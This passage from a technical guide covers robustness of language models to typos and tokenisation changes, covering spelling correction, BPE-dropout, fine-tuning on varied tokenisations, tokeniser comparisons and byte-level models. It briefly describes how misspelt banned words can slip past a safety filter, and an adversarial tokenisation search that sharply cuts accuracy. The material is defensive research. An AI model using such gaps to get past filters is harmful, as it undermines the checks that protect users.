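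Measured gains from spelling correction are mixed. In 2017, Google's spell-checker recovered only about a third of what Google Translate lost to natural errors on German, and Llama-3.1-8B did far worse on BoolQ after correcting the questions itself. Many large models lose little accuracy to ordinary typos, so a corrector may do more harm than good. Correction is more useful for a keyword index, which can't match "refnud" to "refund". A system with such an index can search for both spellings instead of replacing one with the other.

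### Sending the same text to every component

If only some components receive the cleaned text, the system's components may interpret the same message differently. A filter that runs before spelling correction may miss a misspelt banned word, which the corrector then restores for the main model. Cleaning the text before filtering also fails if the filter checks the cleaned copy but the model receives the original, which the filter has not checked.

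The simplest remedy is to clean each message once, when it enters the system, and pass the result to every component. Documents in a search index should be cleaned the same way, or a cleaned query for "paypal" won't match a page that spells it with a Cyrillic а. The system should also keep the original text for passwords, displaying names and questions about the exact characters. If the main model receives the original text, the filter has to check that version too.

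### How varied tokenisation in training began

Training on several tokenisations of the same text can help a model handle retokenised text, which cleaning can't fix because the characters are already correct. The idea comes from machine translation, where Kudo proposed subword regularisation in 2018 and Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita proposed BPE-dropout in 2020.

BPE-dropout changes how the tokeniser applies its merges:

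1. Split the word into characters.
2. List every merge that could apply now, and delete each from the list with probability p.
3. Apply the remaining merge that the tokeniser learned earliest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no merge remains on the list.

Setting p = 0 gives the canonical tokenisation, and p = 1 gives single characters. With the toy vocabulary from the first section, p = 0.1 leaves "young" whole 79% of the time. It produces "you / ng" 9% of the time and "you / n / g" 8%, and the other four tokenisations make up the remaining 4%. The training program draws a new tokenisation each time the word appears, so the model learns from several versions.

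Subword regularisation needs a tokeniser that assigns a probability to each vocabulary entry. The probability of a tokenisation is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The program samples tokenisations in proportion to that product raised to a power α. If "young" has probability 0.01, "you" 0.05 and "ng" 0.02, then the split "you / ng" has probability 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. With α = 1, the program chooses the whole word ten times as often as this split. With α = 0.5 the ratio falls to about three, and with α = 0 every tokenisation is equally likely.

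The strength of BPE-dropout is hard to control. Steger and colleagues applied it 50,000 times to a 15-word sentence with the Llama 3 tokeniser. With p = 0.5, it added 22 splits on average, but the number ranged from 6 to 44. They compared it with methods that add a chosen number of splits. The simplest, StochasTok, repeatedly splits tokens into pairs, which favours some tokenisations and never reaches others. They also developed two methods that sample tokenisations uniformly. One samples within each canonical token, and the other, Uniform-K, samples over the whole text.

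### Showing varied examples in the prompt

One way to use varied tokenisation needs no training. Steger and colleagues put ten solved examples before each question and retokenised both the examples and the question. The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with StochasTok adding about one split per canonical token to the examples.

| Test | Canonical question, canonical examples | Canonical question, split examples | Random question, canonical examples | Random question, split examples |
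|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter puzzles | 83.9 | 87.7 | 70.3 | 81.8 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 78.1 | 77.4 | 71.3 | 74.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.3 | 67.1 | 63.0 | 63.9 |
| PIQA (physical tasks) | 81.4 | 81.9 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Split examples recovered most of the loss on letter puzzles but much less on the other tests. They also improved the puzzle score for canonical questions, so part of the gain may come from showing the model how words are spelled. The choice of sampling method made little difference here. Adding split examples makes the prompt longer, and it works only where the developer can control the model's tokens.

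### Fine-tuning on varied tokenisations

Fine-tuning produced larger gains. Steger and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on 10,000 letter puzzles, with ten random tokenisations of each. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. When the model was trained only on canonical tokens, its accuracy on new puzzles was 94.0%, and uniformly sampled tokenisations lowered it by 29.8%. The next table shows the change after training on varied tokenisations.

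| Sampling method in training | One extra split per ten tokens | One extra split per two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| StochasTok | −11.7% | −0.5% |
| Uniform within each token | −8.8% | −0.1% |
| Uniform-K | −4.8% | −0.6% |

Accuracy with canonical tokens stayed between 93.6% and 96.2%. The trained model needs no more compute to run. Uniform sampling helped most when training included few splits. With more splits, all three methods removed nearly all of the accuracy loss.

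The methods differed more against tokenisations chosen to cause errors. Steger and colleagues used a search that starts with the canonical tokens, tries many small changes and keeps the one that most favours a wrong answer. This search lowered the accuracy of the canonically trained model from 94% to 6.1%, but a model trained with Uniform-K still scored 69.6%.

Steger and colleagues credit uniform sampling for part of this protection, but in their follow-up experiment, sampling uniformly from StochasTok's original set of tokenisations brought no significant improvement. Letting StochasTok split a token into three pieces at once widened that set and made the model more robust to stronger searches. Developers should therefore care more about which tokenisations can appear in training than about making them equally probable.

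Training on varied tokenisations also brought the hidden states of differently split versions of a word closer to those of the canonical version, especially in deeper layers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same puzzles did not have this effect.

These conditions are favourable because training and testing used the same kind of puzzle and mostly common English words. Ghosh and Jyothi tried a harder transfer, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 1,116 English science questions and testing it on similar questions in many languages. In their most varied training set, each group of ten copies of a question included one canonical version, one character-level version, and eight spread evenly over lengths from one to three times the canonical length. The "mixed" set replaced those eight with random versions.

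| Training data | Canonical | Random | Characters | Relative loss, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 78.3 | 71.8 | 66.0 | 8.5% |
| 1 canonical copy | 79.2 | 72.3 | 66.3 | 9.0% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2 | 73.7 | 67.9 | 9.4% |
| 30 mixed copies | 81.2 | 74.0 | 68.2 | 9.0% |
| 30 copies spread over lengths | 81.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 | 8.6% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy in every column, and training in English helped in other languages too, but it left the model about as sensitive to how words were split. The relative loss under random tokenisation was 8.5% before fine-tuning and 8.6% after the best version of it. For character-level tokens, the loss fell only from 16.0% to 15.5%. Ghosh and Jyothi nevertheless call this fine-tuning an effective way to reduce sensitivity to tokenisation.

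Most of the gain also came from repetition. Training on thirty canonical copies raised accuracy on random tokenisations by 1.9 points, compared with 3.0 for the most varied set. The transfer from English may therefore come largely from practice with science questions and their answer format. The small training set may explain why Ghosh and Jyothi saw much less improvement in robustness than Steger and colleagues, and Qwen3-8B also had much less lost accuracy to recover.

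Models can be trained on misspelt text in the same way, as charCNN and Llama-2-13B were, if the misspellings don't change the correct answers.

### Pretraining on varied tokenisations

Varying the tokens from the start of training takes far more compute, so Steger and colleagues tested it on a model with only 50 million parameters. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average −ln(probability) per token. Lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. Training with one extra split per two tokens lowered perplexity on similarly split text from 475 to 30, but raised it on canonically tokenised text from 30 to 53.

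The rise occurred partly because the model was trained to write split words as well as read them, so it gave some probability to tokenisations that never occur in canonical text. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy also fell from 37.8% to 33.0% with canonical tokens, though it rose from 27.2% to 31.2% with split ones. Fine-tuning can avoid much of this harm by varying only the question's tokenisation and keeping the answer canonical.

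Pretraining with varied tokens gave only mild protection once the researchers fine-tuned the model on puzzles with canonical tokens. The model became much more robust when they used varied tokens in fine-tuning too. For a developer who already has a pretrained model, fine-tuning is therefore the better place to start.

The experiment also gives early, mixed evidence on whether training on split words helps with other changes. Steger and colleagues ran the small model on the TokSuite questions with canonical tokens. After the training, accuracy rose from 29.3% to 41.5% on questions with neighbouring-key errors but fell from 58.5% to 41.5% on questions with altered contractions. These percentages fit sets of 41 questions, so the model answered five more questions correctly in the first set and seven fewer in the second. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 37.5% to 36.2%.

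### Choosing a different tokeniser

Comparing existing models can't show which tokeniser is most robust, because the models also differ in size and training data. To remove those differences, Altıntaş and colleagues gave each of their 14 models about one billion parameters outside its token tables and trained it on 100 billion tokens in English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Persian. They also gave tokens that appear in several vocabularies the same starting vectors.

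Their test set has about 5,000 questions. It starts from easy items such as "The capital of France is", which most of the models answer correctly. Native speakers then wrote altered versions that people might type. The table shows the share of their accuracy on the unaltered questions that five of the models lost on the altered ones. "Noise" includes typos, look-alike characters, spacing errors and mistakes from scanned text.

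| Tokeniser | English spelling and grammar | English noise | Noise in other languages | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 8% | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 4% | 14% | 18% | 22% |
| XGLM | 10% | 12% | 22% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2 | 11% | 15% | 24% | 26% |
| Tekken | 18% | 14% | 21% | 27% |

TokenMonster did best on average, even though its vocabulary has only 32,000 entries and comes from English text alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect this is because it represents words more consistently. Many tokenisers have separate entries for "hello" with and without a space before it, while TokenMonster uses the same entry for both.

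TokenMonster's robustness comes with lower clean accuracy. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) tested the 14 models on standard English benchmarks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the TokenMonster version scored 17.4%, the lowest of the 14, compared with 23.7% for the Llama version. TokenMonster's average loss in TokSuite is also lowered by a category where it did 7% better on altered words than on clean ones, which may be due more to a low clean score than to robustness.

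The experiment by Altıntaş and colleagues shows that the tokeniser affects robustness, but it provides only weak evidence for their conclusion that the tokeniser matters more than model size. In their size comparison, the average loss was 26% for Llama-style models with 300 million and one billion parameters, and 22% for one with seven billion. That four-point difference is nearly as large as the range across all the tokenisers except TokenMonster, which was 22% to 27%. Size helped most with noise, which fits the results of earlier typo tests.

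### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model needs no learned subword vocabulary, so a typo can't replace a familiar token with unrelated ones. This gave ByT5 the smallest loss on English spelling and grammar in TokSuite, but only an average result on English noise. The performance of char2char, an older character-level translation system, collapsed on noisy text, so access to letters alone doesn't make a model robust.

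Reading single bytes takes more computation because it makes the input at least four times as long. ByT5's 100 billion training tokens covered about 100 gigabytes of text, compared with 471 gigabytes for the same number of Gemma-2 tokens. Newer models therefore combine bytes into groups, or patches, inside the network. A small encoder turns the bytes of each patch into one vector, a large transformer processes the patches, and a small decoder turns its output back into bytes.

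Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, choose the patches by how predictable the text is. A separate model with 100 million parameters predicts each byte, and its uncertainty is the entropy

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v),

where the sum covers all possible next bytes v. In one version of the method, a new patch begins wherever H exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 bits. After "The young ", 16 letters might be equally likely, which gives 4 bits, so the next letter starts a patch. After "The young sw", only a and i might be plausible, which gives 1 bit, so the next letter joins the current patch. Difficult places thus get more of the large transformer's computation. The model also adds information about the preceding two to seven bytes to each byte's vector, so the undamaged parts of a misspelt word can still be familiar.

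Pagnoni and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind (BLT) with a Llama 3 model trained on the same data with the same amount of computation. They used HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four continuations. They also tested Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16 times as much text.

| Text | Llama 3, 1 trillion tokens | BLT, 1 trillion tokens | Llama 3.1, 16 trillion tokens |
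|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.1 | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Letters dropped | 53.8 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| Letters repeated | 57.0 | 66.6 | 61.5 |
| Random capitals | 55.3 | 65.7 | 65.0 |
| All capitals | 72.9 | 77.3 | 76.5 |
| Capitals separated by spaces | 45.6 | 57.9 | 61.3 |

BLT beat the matched Llama 3 model on every kind of noise. After correction for guessing, BLT kept an average of 72% of its clean score, compared with 59% for Llama 3. (These figures use the mean of the five noise scores, which is 65.1 for BLT, although Pagnoni and colleagues list it as 64.3.) But Llama 3.1 kept 71%, so training a subword model on much more data made it nearly as robust as BLT. More data did not help in the same way with tasks about letters. On CUTE, BLT scored 54.1%, Llama 3 27.5% and Llama 3.1 20.0%.

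BLT's patches average about 4.5 bytes, close to the length of a Llama 3 token, so its large transformer runs for roughly as many steps as Llama 3 would on the same text. Its main drawback is that it requires training a new model from scratch. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) avoided most of that training by converting Olmo 3 7B, an existing subword model. They first froze its transformer and trained new byte-level parts to imitate the old tokeniser, using 9.8 billion tokens of text. They then trained the whole model on another 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number typically used in pretraining.

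Bolmo ends a patch where the vectors of neighbouring bytes differ greatly. H-Net, which Hwang and colleagues published in 2025, makes a similar comparison but uses only the current and previous bytes. Bolmo also uses the next byte when it processes a prompt. This lets it end a patch after "flower" in "flowerbed" without doing so in "flowers", as a subword tokeniser can. H-Net learns its boundaries together with the rest of the network, while Bolmo learns them from the subword tokeniser and matches it more than 99% of the time.

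Bolmo, the converted model, comes close to Olmo 3 on standard benchmarks and does much better on tasks about letters. Those tasks don't measure whether typos change its answers to ordinary questions. Since Bolmo imitates a subword tokeniser's boundaries, a typo probably still changes how it groups the text, although it can now read the letters in each group.

### Testing the repaired system

After a repair, testers should repeat the original tests, score them the same way, and add perturbations that the repair did not use. If the training data contained neighbouring-key errors, the new test could use missing letters or errors from real messages. If the cleaning program removes a fixed list of invisible characters, the new test should include some that are not on the list. Otherwise, a good result may mean only that the repair works on the cases its developer anticipated.

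Testers should include clean accuracy in the same report, since every repair described here can lower it. For input cleaning, the clean test set should include Persian and Sinhala sentences, emoji, unusual names, formulas and program code. For a change to the model, testers should give the clean score, the perturbed score and the relative loss. In Ghosh and Jyothi's experiment, the perturbed score alone would have suggested a gain in robustness, but the relative loss does not confirm it.

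Testers should also rerun the failed cases on both the old and the repaired system. Suppose the old system failed 100 questions, and the repaired one answers 20 of them correctly. If the old system also gets 15 right on the rerun, because its output is partly random, the repair probably accounts for only about five of the 20.

A developer who makes several repairs needs to test each one separately before combining them. A spelling corrector that helps the search index may damage the main model's input text, and a combined score could hide that damage.
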